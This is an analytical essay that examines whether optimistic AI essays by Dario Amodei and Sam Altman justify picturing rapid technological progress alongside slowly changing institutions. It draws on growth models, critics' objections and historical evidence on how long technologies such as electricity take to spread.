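# Fast technology and slow politics in optimistic AI essays: a prediction or an unexamined default?

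## The picture of fast technology in a slow society, and the argument behind it

Several well-known essays about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) describe a near future in which science and technology advance by decades within a few years, while politics, law, culture and family life keep changing at about their usual speed. A speed mismatch is a situation, real or only described in writing, in which technology changes much faster than the society around it.

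The best-known example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay published in October 2024 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei thinks that within five to ten years of AI reaching a certain level, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150. He also expects the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, to improve. The US government therefore still runs these programmes in a future where people may live to 150. Amodei hopes for fairer courts and stronger democracies too, though with much less confidence than he has in the cures. The courts and democracies he describes are still recognisably those of today.

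A writer might have good reasons for pairing fast technology with a slow society. Or the familiar society might be an unexamined default, present because the writer never considered changing it.

### Powerful AI and the speed-up factor

Amodei writes of "powerful AI" because he dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence". He means a system that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, and works on its own for hours, days or weeks. It runs in millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and the people who use it. The five to ten years start when such a system exists. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) thought it likely to arrive if existing trends held for another year or two, so by his own account the five to ten years had not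 yet started in June 2026.

Once it does start, Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine to happen in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Progress would be ten times faster than usual if 50 years' worth took 5 years or 100 years' worth took 10, which fits his own guess of at least tenfold. But his ranges also allow a speed-up of only fivefold, if 50 years' worth took 10 years, or of twentyfold, if 100 years' worth took 5.

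The speedup factor doesn't show when the progress arrives. Amodei is very sceptical of a century of progress in one year, a factor of 100, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, a factor of 100 to 200. He can hold both views because he thinks research has a delay that no amount of intelligence removes. Cells take time to grow, and some experiments must wait for the results of others. If that delay were three years, say, a century of progress in one year would be impossible, but a great deal could arrive in the fourth year, since many lines of research can run side by side. The same factor can therefore describe inventions that arrive steadily or inventions that arrive together after a long wait, and a legislature would have far more trouble with the second.

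Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, calculate how much research a factor of ten would take across technology as a whole. The answer is about 600 times as much as today. They use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. The exponent β, which they set at 2.4, allows for progress getting harder as the easy ideas are used up. With research effort growing at 4% a year, about the average of the past century, technology grows at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To make it grow ten times as fast, research effort must jump about 21.5-fold at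 once and then grow by 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by about 29, so the total increase is 21.5 × 29, or a little over 600-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would supply many times this much. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, and yields more than 300 years of progress. They concede that human drug trials, experiments that must run one after another, and shortages of laboratory equipment would all reduce the result, but they still expect more than a century of progress in the decade. The size of that reduction is the weakest point of the estimate, because the equation counts only thinking and includes none of these limits.

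There is now some direct evidence to set beside the model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that science as a whole will speed up. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, points to mathematics, where people have used AI to propose solutions to long-standing problems, among them the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. His cases from biology are at an earlier stage: viruses designed with AI, and drugs that are still in trials. (Clark is hardly a neutral observer, as he says himself.)

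### Five speeds, and two forms of the picture

"Technology" and "society" are too coarse for testing any of this. At least five things can each have a speed of their own. Take a future drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease:

- AI capability is how good the systems are at the work that leads to the drug.
- Invention is the drug itself, once it exists and works.
- Spread of use is the share of people who could benefit and actually take it. New technologies have often needed decades for this.
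- Institutional change is how quickly legislatures, agencies, courts and pension funds alter their rules in response.
- Culture and family life cover such things as when people expect to retire and who looks after an aged parent.

A large increase in research effort is weak evidence of how much technology will improve or how quickly it will spread. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, a ten-million-fold increase in research effort advances technology by a factor of about thirty. Amodei separately guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. One could accept his forecast for invention and reject his forecast for spread.

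The picture has a strong form, in which society stays much the same throughout the fast period, and a weak form, in which society also changes, but some years later. Even the weak form implies a large gap. If technology advances ten times faster than before, a law that comes five years late is behind by what used to be fifty years of progress, roughly like applying a law from 1975 to the machines of 2025.

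MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the decade after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, the first moon landing comes in mid-1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. If people do not speed up too, it is as if they had lived through the real century awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

### Four premises

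Amodei does not lay out the picture as a formal argument. One that would make it coherent needs four premises:

1. AI can multiply the rate of invention.
2. Institutions and habits keep to human speed.
3. Slow institutions do not hold back the fast inventions.
4. Fast inventions do not force institutions and habits to change quickly, or break them.

If all four claims are true, decades of invention arrive within a few years in a society much like today's. The weak form can still be true if inventions force change, as long as the change comes some years later and nothing breaks in the meantime.

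It is plausible that institutions will keep to human speed, because people do not think or learn faster when computers do, and many institutions run on fixed calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that during the Covid pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new drugs, held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. They think AI advisers might help a good deal, but that the speed of human thought and fixed calendars would still limit how quickly institutions can make good decisions.

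Even a society that moves at human speed can change a great deal before the fast period begins. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make this objection in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They judged that only six of fourteen tasks medical scientists do need abstract reasoning alone. The others require things like laboratory work and long coordination with other people. An AI that could do the whole job could do most other jobs too, so they expect waves of automation to displace workers and shift public opinion before science takes off. In 2026, AI reached the frontier of mathematics without first taking over most ordinary work, which is some evidence against that order of events. But mathematics doesn't require laboratory work, which is a large part of their objection.

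Amodei expects slow institutions to hold the inventions back at first. He lists legal requirements on trials and the behaviour of governments among the things that limit what intelligence can do. Over time he expects AI to find ways round them, and he suggests a better system of clinical trials, new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, and science good enough to make human trials cheaper or less necessary. Only the better science leaves institutions as they were. The other two are themselves rapid institutional change, so anyone who relies on them has given up the premise that institutions stay slow.

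Social Security is a good test of the remaining premise, that fast inventions leave institutions unchanged. Amodei expects its finances to improve because the ratio of working-age to retired people will change drastically. But if everyone works from 22 to 67, someone who dies at 80 works about three and a half years for each year of retirement, while someone who dies at 150 works about half a year for each. The ratio gets worse unless people retire decades later, which would take a new pension law and a new idea of what a career is. Nobody would turn 150 within the decade, Medicare would spend less on cancer, and Amodei adds that faster productivity growth could transform the sums. The programme might well survive, but it seems less likely to survive unchanged.

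### Where technology and institutions meet

The premises that institutions do not hold back inventions and that inventions do not upset institutions are each believable alone, but they are harder to believe together. Suppose laboratories send a drug agency ten times as many good drugs each year. If the agency reviews them at its usual rate, drugs pile up and the institution is holding back the inventions. If it overhauls its methods to keep up, an institution has changed quickly. If patients get the drugs without waiting for its review, the agency has effectively broken down, because it no longer decides which drugs people take.

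*AI and Leviathan* (2023), a scenario by Sam Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, follows that last branch. Hammond assumes that the US government changes little or not at all while AI advances. By 2032 to 2035 in the scenario, lifesaving drugs are stuck at the FDA, gray markets have emerged, and individual states are passing laws to bypass the approval process. *SLOMODEMO*, a research proposal by the political scientist Kees van Kersbergen, describes a similar choice for legislatures. Democracies can decide faster by circumventing democratic procedure, or keep the procedure and solve problems badly.

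Real cases have tended to satisfy one premise but not the other. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber spread too fast for city taxi commissions to hold them back. But in markets like New York, by Hammond's figures, the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and private platforms took over much of the commissions' role. Nuclear power did not reshape society in this way, partly because society limited its use. Amodei himself counts it among the technologies that work but have had much less effect because of regulation or misplaced fear.

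Both premises require technology and society to be only loosely connected, and both can hold, because each can have little effect on the other. A new theorem, for example, needs no licence, and most households never hear of it. But the value of cures for ageing and machines that replace human labour lies in what they change in hospitals, workplaces and homes. An invention that does more for people also involves more institutions.

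Amodei replies, at least for medicine, that an institution can be slow with each case and still handle many at once. If approval takes a year and a thousand drugs go through it side by side, they are all delayed by only that one year, and a tenfold speed-up is still possible. He adds that drugs which work very well get through faster than the marginal ones that now fill the trials. So an agency could keep its rules and pace and need only more capacity. Whether it would still be the same slow institution depends on how much more it needs and whether it could hire or automate that quickly.

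### Telling a prediction from a default

A prediction differs from an unexamined default in that the person making it can explain what keeps technology fast and society slow, can say what happens where the two meet, and has made a claim that could turn out wrong.

The 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons* is a pure example of an unexamined default. As Real Life's *Same Old* points out, a robot maid does most of the Jetsons' housework, yet Jane Jetson is still a housewife who serves her husband refreshments. The cartoon never explains why the robot changed the chores but not the marriage. Fiction can leave this unexplained, but forecasters should give a reason. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, raises the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. He also writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families. No doubt they will,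 but that would be just as true if households had changed beyond recognition, so it isn't a forecast that households will remain recognizable.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote that legislation is slow, often for the good reason that governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily, and that AI can go from a toy to powerful AI in the years Congress can take to act. He thus explains why legislation is slow and what results from the mismatch, and a Congress that passed a major AI law within months would prove him wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) had already called the coming transition "turbulent" and doubted whether social and political systems were mature enough for it. His 2024 essay, by contrast, describes what the world might look like if everything goes right. Such a hopeful scenario does not have to be likely, but its parts must be consistent with each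 other.

The opposite assumption, that society must change as fast as its machines, is old and can be just as unexamined. The R Street Institute quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann linking accelerating technology to changes in "the mode of human life", and replies that earlier technological revolutions often left the basic shape of daily life intact. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain that some non-fiction writers assume advanced AI will dissolve human institutions, and consider the complications less carefully than novelists usually do.

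Passing the test doesn't make a forecast right. Hammond's scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation gives reasons for the government's slowness, including judicial review and the Senate filibuster, describes what happens when the drugs reach the FDA, and provides dates. It may still be wrong, and anyone will be able to check by 2035.

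## What AI company chiefs wrote in 2024 and 2025

Two rival chief executives wrote the best known of these essays. Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Altman wrote three short ones: *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024, *Three Observations* in February 2025 and *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. Neither man set out to write about how fast society changes, so readers have to piece together their views from asides, footnotes and a few sentences about ordinary activities such as swimming in lakes.

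### Five things that limit intelligence

Amodei comes closest to a theory of speed. He borrows from economics the idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot, and in the same way some tasks gain little from more intelligence. Once intelligence is plentiful, whatever is still scarce becomes the bottleneck, meaning the step that does not speed up when the others do and so limits the speed of the whole. Amodei's list of likely bottlenecks has five items:

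- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals and hardware take their own time, and so does anything that involves communicating with people.
- Need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and cleverer physicists might be stuck at the same point.
- Intrinsic complexity: in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a vastly better computer can predict only slightly further ahead.
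- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments stand in the way of some changes.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

The argument that society will change slowly rests mainly on constraints from humans, by which Amodei means two things. The first is that many social arrangements are inefficient or even harmful but hard to change within the rules. These arrangements have reduced the impact of inventions that worked, such as supersonic flight and even elevators. The second is that AI could do some things only by breaking laws, harming people or "messing up society", and Amodei thinks an aligned AI, one that reliably acts as people would want it to, would not want to do them.

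In Amodei's account, society changes slowly partly because AI systems behave well. If they don't, that constraint disappears, and Amodei says the discussion then returns to risks. Even if they do, good behavior limits only the changes that AI systems initiate. A thousand firms could legally replace their accounts departments with software, and together they could change a town a great deal.

Amodei thinks that over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" both the human limits and the others, except physical laws. Better laboratory methods might replace experiments on live animals, and AI might help build the larger accelerator that physicists need. He expects AI that builds better AI to matter less than people might think, because cells take just as long to grow however clever the system is.

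In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei says the key question is how fast AI will bring change and in what order, and he sets out to answer it for five areas. He gives a speed-up for medicine and neuroscience and a target growth rate for poor countries, but no rate for government or work.

### Bodies and minds

The technical claims about medicine are far more detailed than the social ones. Besides the cures and the lifespan of 150, Amodei expects what he calls "biological freedom", in which people fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction. He sees this as a continuation of the past seventy years' advances in birth control and fertility treatment. He also thinks a lifespan of 150 might give enough time for further advances that most people now alive could live as long as they want, though he doesn't guarantee that this is biologically possible.

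On the social side, he writes about pension finances, fair access to treatment, and children who will think of any disease the way we think of scurvy. He doesn't discuss when people would marry or have children if they could have them at any age, or who would inherit a house if its owners kept living in it. He asks readers to reflect on how different this world would be, then moves on to neuroscience.

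Amodei doesn't claim that families would stay as they are. He makes no forecast about them, which could be an unexamined default or a decision to stick to his subject. One of his footnotes contains a better defence than anything in the main text. He points out that even if scientists doubled the human lifespan within the decade, they might not know it yet. People can hardly rearrange their careers and marriages around a fact nobody has established, so social change would come some years after the invention. He doesn't use the point this way, but it would support the weak form of the picture. It does less for reproduction, because if women could safely have children at sixty, everyone would know within a year or two.

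In neuroscience he expects cures for most mental illness, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction, and help with ordinary troubles such as a quick temper or poor concentration. His line "Perhaps the world will not be visibly different on the outside" nearly sums up the picture of fast technology and slow politics, but he then suspects that better mental health will ease many other problems, including some that seem political or economic. Later in the essay he expects it to strengthen democracy, because mentally healthier people are less likely to support authoritarian leaders.

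These remarks are hard to reconcile. If a treatment relieved the fear and resentment of tens of millions of voters, the difference would be visible from the outside at the next election. It might not have that effect, since a correlation between poor mental health and authoritarian views doesn't show that treating poor mental health makes people less authoritarian. The premise that habits change at human speed depends on people keeping roughly the temperaments they have now. Of all the inventions in the essay, a cheap and safe way to change temperament seems the most likely to make that premise false, and Amodei doesn't consider how it would affect the speed of politics.

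### Growth of 20% a year

Amodei is less sure about economics and politics than about biology. He calls the compressed 21st century his "basic prediction", but he is only "hopeful, though not confident" about fast economic growth in poor countries. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI will favour democracy or peace in the way it favours health. He explains that intelligence is obviously useful for developing technology, whereas economies face many more human constraints, and both sides in a political conflict can use the same AI.

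This declining confidence reflects uncertainty about which way politics will go, not a forecast that society will change slowly. Propaganda and surveillance, the two uses of AI that worry him most in this part of the essay, could make a country's politics worse very quickly.

Amodei's "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the natural spread of new technology. He estimates that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years, but only the ten-year estimate is close. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a head, income would reach about $5,000 after five years of 20% growth and roughly $12,400 after ten, a little below China's $13,000 or so. Allowing for the region's population growth of around 2.5% a year, the ten-year figure drops below $10,000.

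The half that depends on better decisions needs governments to change quickly, and slow institutions would hold it back. Amodei doesn't think governments will or should hand their economic policy over to an AI. But he notes that planners in East Asia achieved growth of about 10% a year with a few policies, such as export-led growth, and he thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might match or beat that. He says that how to get governments to adopt them is an important question, but he leaves it open. He also names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles. East Asia's decades of fast growth also brought political change. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships for much of that time and democracies by the end of it.

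His most useful remark about how fast society moves comes in a passage on people who refuse new treatments. He argues that movements against technology have mostly been loud but had little effect, at least where each person decides alone. Individuals end up adopting most health and consumer products. The technologies that society has held back, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective political decision. Mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa because people could simply buy them.

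This is a proper argument for a speed mismatch. It gives a reason, identifies where to expect speed and where to expect delay, and could turn out wrong. But it also points to a problem with the picture, because private choices add up to public problems. If each family can decide for itself to take the pill that slows ageing, families will adopt it quickly, but only a legislature can adapt the pension system to the result.

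### An "eternal 1991"

Amodei mostly recommends a strategy for world politics instead of forecasting it. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure the supply chain for AI, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to any country willing to support it, until its opponents preferred the same bargain to further competition. If all went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved, when the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had won for good seemed most plausible.

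The phrase sits oddly with the compressed 21st century, because it has politics settling permanently into a past year while medicine makes a hundred years of progress in ten. Dean Ball, in Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025), reads the essay as describing a future that perhaps even secures the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. That end state looks familiar, but politics would have to move unusually fast to reach it. Within a few years, the coalition would have to form, gain a decisive military lead and draw much of the world to its side, which would be one of the fastest rearrangements of power on record.

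Amodei expects slower change within each country. He thinks free information would tilt governments towards democracy only gradually, in a "long and protracted fight". In existing democracies, he imagines AI that helps judges be more impartial without replacing them, and AI that gets people every benefit they are legally entitled to. He calls these ideas vague and possibly too utopian.

He doesn't explain why judges, agencies and elections would still exist in roughly their present form. He comes closest near the end, where he argues that simple intuitions about fairness and autonomy lead people towards the rule of law and democracy, at least as a statistical tendency. That is a reason to expect such values to do well over a long period, but it gives little indication of what a court or a parliament would look like ten years after powerful AI. He didn't explicitly describe politics as slow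 until Amodei (2026), where he compared it to Treebeard, the ponderous talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

### An economy that stops making sense

Amodei predicts the largest social change in his section on work. In the short term, he thinks, people will keep their jobs through comparative advantage, the principle that people benefit from doing what they are relatively best at even if someone else is better at everything. If AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% becomes more valuable and expands to fill people's time. In the long run, he thinks, AI will become so good and so cheap that comparative advantage will no longer protect jobs. At that point "our current economic setup will no longer make sense", and people will need to discuss how else to organise the economy.

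He suggests a universal basic income, though he suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. He also suggests an economy of AI systems that distribute resources to people according to the systems' own criteria for what to reward. On this subject, at least, he does not assume that society will stay familiar.

He doesn't make clear when the upheaval would come. "In the long run" suggests some time after the decade of cures, but he says only that the human economy may go on making sense "even a little past" the arrival of powerful AI. If "a little" means three years, the upheaval would come in the middle of the compressed century. That would undercut his hopes for Social Security, which gets most of its money from a tax on wages, because working-age people who earn nothing would pay nothing into it. A very rich country could find the money elsewhere, for example by taxing profits, but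 it would have to pass a major new law.

He thinks people would cope because civilisation has already moved from hunting to farming, from farming to feudalism and from feudalism to industry. This is decent evidence that societies can survive a complete change in how they make a living, but the move to farming took thousands of years and industrialisation took generations, so it is poor evidence that they can do it in a few years.

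Amodei replies in a footnote to readers who will find his forecasts tame. People can handle only so much change at once, he writes, and the pace he describes is "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". He thinks society would be changing about as fast as it safely can, so he doesn't believe in the strong form of the picture of fast technology and slow politics.

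The footnote also raises a problem, because Amodei works out the pace of medicine from how long experiments take and how many times scientists must repeat them, and nothing about cell growth ties that pace to how fast voters and families can adjust. It would be a coincidence if the two paces were nearly equal, and he gives no separate estimate of what society can absorb. An AI that took care not to upset society might slow itself down to match, but he didn't arrive at the figure of ten that way.

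### Altman on jobs, families and lakes

Altman writes more briefly and argues less. He writes in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years). He expects fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics to become commonplace eventually, as the technology site Futurism noted. He says the labour market could change significantly in the coming years, but that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think".

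This is at least a claim about speed, but Altman gives no reason for it, and it is hard to check without knowing how fast most people in 2024 expected jobs to change. Chris McKay partly agrees in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, writing that most jobs may change slowly but that the ways of doing office work are quickly becoming obsolete. A count of job titles would then show slow change even though daily office work might be changing fast. Altman's emphasis has since shifted. In June 2025 he expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but in 2026, as eWeek reported in *Sam Altman Pushes Back on AI ‘Jobs Apocalypse’ Predictions*, he no longer expected the disaster that some AI companies were predicting.

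In *Three Observations*, Altman writes that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Over ten years, that rate would reduce the cost ten-billion-fold. The world has about eight billion people, so this may be the basis for his claim that anyone in 2035 should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. If he is right, a court in 2035 might face litigants who can each apply that much capacity to a case as minor as a parking fine.

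Altman writes that the world never changes all at once and that life "will go on mostly the same in the short run", though he doesn't consider the courts. He expected people in 2025 to spend their time mostly as they had in 2024, falling in love, starting families, arguing online and hiking. This was a sensible forecast for a specific year, but that year came before the fast period had begun, so the forecast would have been reasonable whether or not society later broke down.

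In the same essay, he also predicts that AI's long-term effects on society and the economy will be huge, and warns that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He says fixing this might require early intervention, perhaps by giving everyone on Earth an allowance of computing power. Intervening early requires institutions to act before the damage is obvious, which slow institutions seldom do. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he still had no answer to the problem and doubted that anyone else did.

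Altman's reason for hoping that society can keep up is that OpenAI releases its products early and often, which gives society and the technology "time to co-evolve". This reasoning has some merit, because people learn to live with a tool by using it, and a legislature can't hold useful hearings about a product nobody has seen. But frequent releases help only if people can adjust to one before the next arrives. By December 2025 Altman seemed less sure that they could. Fortune (2025) reported that he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that the rate of change worried him and that one could imagine the industry failing to give people time to adapt.

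Critics pick on a passage in *The Gentle Singularity* where Altman writes that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different", because people will still love their families, do creative work, play games and swim in lakes. But in the next paragraph he writes that in other very important ways, the 2030s are likely to be wildly different from any earlier time. Readers tend to remember the first claim, although he is more confident about the second.

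Later in the essay, he turns to institutions. He expects the social contract, meaning the basic terms on which citizens, employers and the state deal with each other, to change gradually rather than all at once. The changes will have added up to something big when people look back "in a few decades". His timetable for science is much shorter. He imagines solving high-energy physics one year and starting to colonise space the next. If science advanced by a decade every year, three decades of gradual social change would coincide with 300 years of ordinary scientific progress. At a decade per month, his most extreme suggestion, the figure would be 3,600 years.

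Altman's main explanation for why fast technology wouldn't bring equally fast political change is that people adapt to almost anything. He says wonders soon become routine, and that after the industrial revolution people found new jobs and new things to want. He also argues that progress follows one smooth exponential curve, which looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back, so living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

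Altman is right that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, but its smoothness doesn't give legislatures more time. If an AI ability doubles every year and a law takes five years to pass, the ability will grow 32-fold while each law is being passed. Altman also expects the rate of progress to rise, which would make the change even larger.

Altman's descriptions of society are also in tension. He says it "adapts quickly" when explaining why the world will cope with superintelligence, but says its basic contract will change over decades when describing how the transition will feel. Both can be true if individuals pick up tools quickly while the public takes a long time to agree on rules, a distinction much like Amodei's between private and collective choices. But then individuals adapting quickly is not evidence that the rules will be ready in time. Elsewhere in 2025, according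 to eWeek, Altman said he expected the social contract to change significantly, especially if the transition was quick, which sounds more like a forecast of upheaval than anything in the June essay.

### How low is the bar?

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people in 1000 BCE, and plausibly in 100,000 BCE, also loved their families, made things, played games and swam in lakes. If that is enough to make a decade "not wildly different", then no decade in human history has been wildly different, and Altman has said little more than that people in the 2030s will be alive.

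This objection seems decisive against using the passage as evidence for a familiar society. Families and lakes are compatible with monarchy, slavery, universal suffrage and a world run by machines. But Altman can reply that he was writing about what matters most to people, and that many forecasts don't include even this much continuity. Some people who study AI expect it to kill everyone, and others expect people to merge with machines until little of ordinary life remains. Compared with those forecasts, a prediction of families and lakes is a substantive claim that could be false. The long history that Mowshowitz cites even supports it a little, since these habits have already survived the arrival of farming, empires and factories.

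Altman also argues for continuity on the grounds that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. Amodei similarly thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. This is a good reason to expect friendships to last, and perhaps some jobs in which customers want a human being, but it is no reason to expect tax codes, schools or parliaments to change slowly.

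Mowshowitz's stronger objection is to the argument from adaptation. He points out that people can't adapt to something that kills them, or to a competitor that is better at everything. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas an AI that outperforms people generally can take the new jobs as well. His example is chess, where a human working with a computer could for a while beat a computer alone, until the human stopped adding anything. He asks whether Altman has a model of a world with robots by 2028 and superintelligence by 2035 in which people mostly go on doing the usual things, and *The Gentle Singularity* doesn't provide one.

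He is more forgiving about the missing policies. A society can't adopt policies that depend on wealth it doesn't yet have, and if people come through the transition alive and in control, they can work out the details afterwards with superintelligent help. But he doubts that ordinary people could still insist on a social contract by then. He expects a very rich society to treat its poorer members well, but he sees nothing that would force its elite to do so. Workers can bargain by threatening to strike, but they lose much of that power once machines replace them. On Altman's timetable of a few decades, much of the bargaining over the new contract would happen after whole classes of workers had lost that power.

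## Why new technologies take decades to spread

Most inventions have historically taken decades to reach people, which makes a few decades for a new social contract seem less absurdly slow, even if science advances ten years every year. This history is probably the best evidence that institutions and habits change at human speed, and economic historians had collected much of it before anyone wrote about powerful AI.

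After someone makes an invention work, it has to be sold and bought, and then the buyers have to rearrange their work around it. The diffusion lag is the time between an invention's first use and its wide, productive use. Much of that lag comes while buyers are rearranging their work, which is easy to forget when dating a technology from its invention.

Rearranging work matters most for general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which most of the economy uses and which keep improving. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues add that such technologies lead to many further inventions. They think AI already appears to fit the description.

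### What electricity did to factories

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David tried to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by studying the spread of electric power. Electric light bulbs existed by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. According to History News Network's account of the paper, there was little sign in 1900 that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

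The design of factory buildings caused the delay. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts that all ran at the same speed. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine so that the belts could reach them, even if this put one step of the work two floors away from the next.

The obvious way to electrify such a factory was to replace the steam engine with a big electric motor and keep everything else. Buteau, summarizing David's argument, notes that this produced almost no measurable gain. The gain came from giving each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could then remove the overhead shafts, use a light, single-story building and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

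But that required a new factory, and the old one usually still worked. David stressed that it seldom paid to scrap a serviceable plant just to get better motors, so firms that were building anyway tended to electrify first. He found that factory electrification gathered momentum only after 1914–17. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) credits looser regulation that let manufacturers experiment, while David put more weight on cheaper power from central stations. In the 1920s, some forty years after the first generating stations, American manufacturing productivity growth sped up, and David traced about half of the speed-up to the spread of electric motors.

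The delay did not require anyone to be stupid or obstructive. A brilliant engineer could perhaps have designed the single-storey factory in 1885 and saved years of trial and error, but the owner of a sound brick mill would still have been right to wait, because the new design would not have made the mill worthless. For AI, it therefore matters how much of the lag comes from not knowing what to do and how much from things people have already built and paid for.

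### An average of 45 years

People retell the story of electricity partly because it fits the argument well, so it may not be typical. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Their method relies on a technology's use growing along a similar curve in most places. If one country's curve looks like another's moved thirty years to the right, the technology arrived there about thirty years later. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, extended the method to 25 technologies and 139 countries. They also used how high each curve sits relative to the others to measure how intensively a country uses a technology once it has it, since a country can get its first tractors early and still have few fifty years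 later. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrive, but falling further behind in how much they use them.

The 45-year average includes poor countries as well as rich ones and old inventions as well as recent ones, so it is far too long as a forecast for AI in the United States. But it measures only the time until a technology arrives, and people still have to rearrange their work after that.

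The lags have also been getting shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimated in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that for a typical technology the differences between countries shrink by 4% a year, which halves them in about 17 years. The differences shrink three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Using this research to argue that AI must take half a century to spread ignores this trend.

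### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) suggest why a useful technology can at first appear to make an economy less productive. Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units a week. It buys AI software and moves ten people from making units to redesigning procedures, tidying up data and training their colleagues. Output falls to 90 units while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten people are creating a better way of running the firm, which is valuable, but the statistics mostly don't count it as output.

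Two years later the ten go back to ordinary work and the firm makes 120 units, so measured productivity is 20% above where it started. That figure overstates what this year's workers and machines produced on their own, because part of the output comes from the redesign, which statisticians never counted as an investment. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

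Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the New York Federal Reserve, applies the curve to AI. The curve is a good explanation of how poor figures today can precede large gains later, but the figures would also be poor if the gains never came. Evidence that firms are redesigning their work is needed to distinguish the two cases.

### Whether AI spreads faster

People have started using AI quickly. A third of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs in the third quarter of 2024, according to the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. By May 2026 the share was 45.2% in the same survey, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). The economists who run the survey calculate that personal computers spread more slowly in workplaces after they went on general sale.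 But a personal computer cost thousands of dollars in today's money, while anyone with a web browser could try a chatbot for free, so comparing user numbers favors chatbots.

Far fewer people use AI every day. According to the consultancy HatchWorks, Gallup found in May 2026 that 52% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 15% used it daily. Nordqvist reports that workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours and estimated that it saved them 2.2% of their hours.

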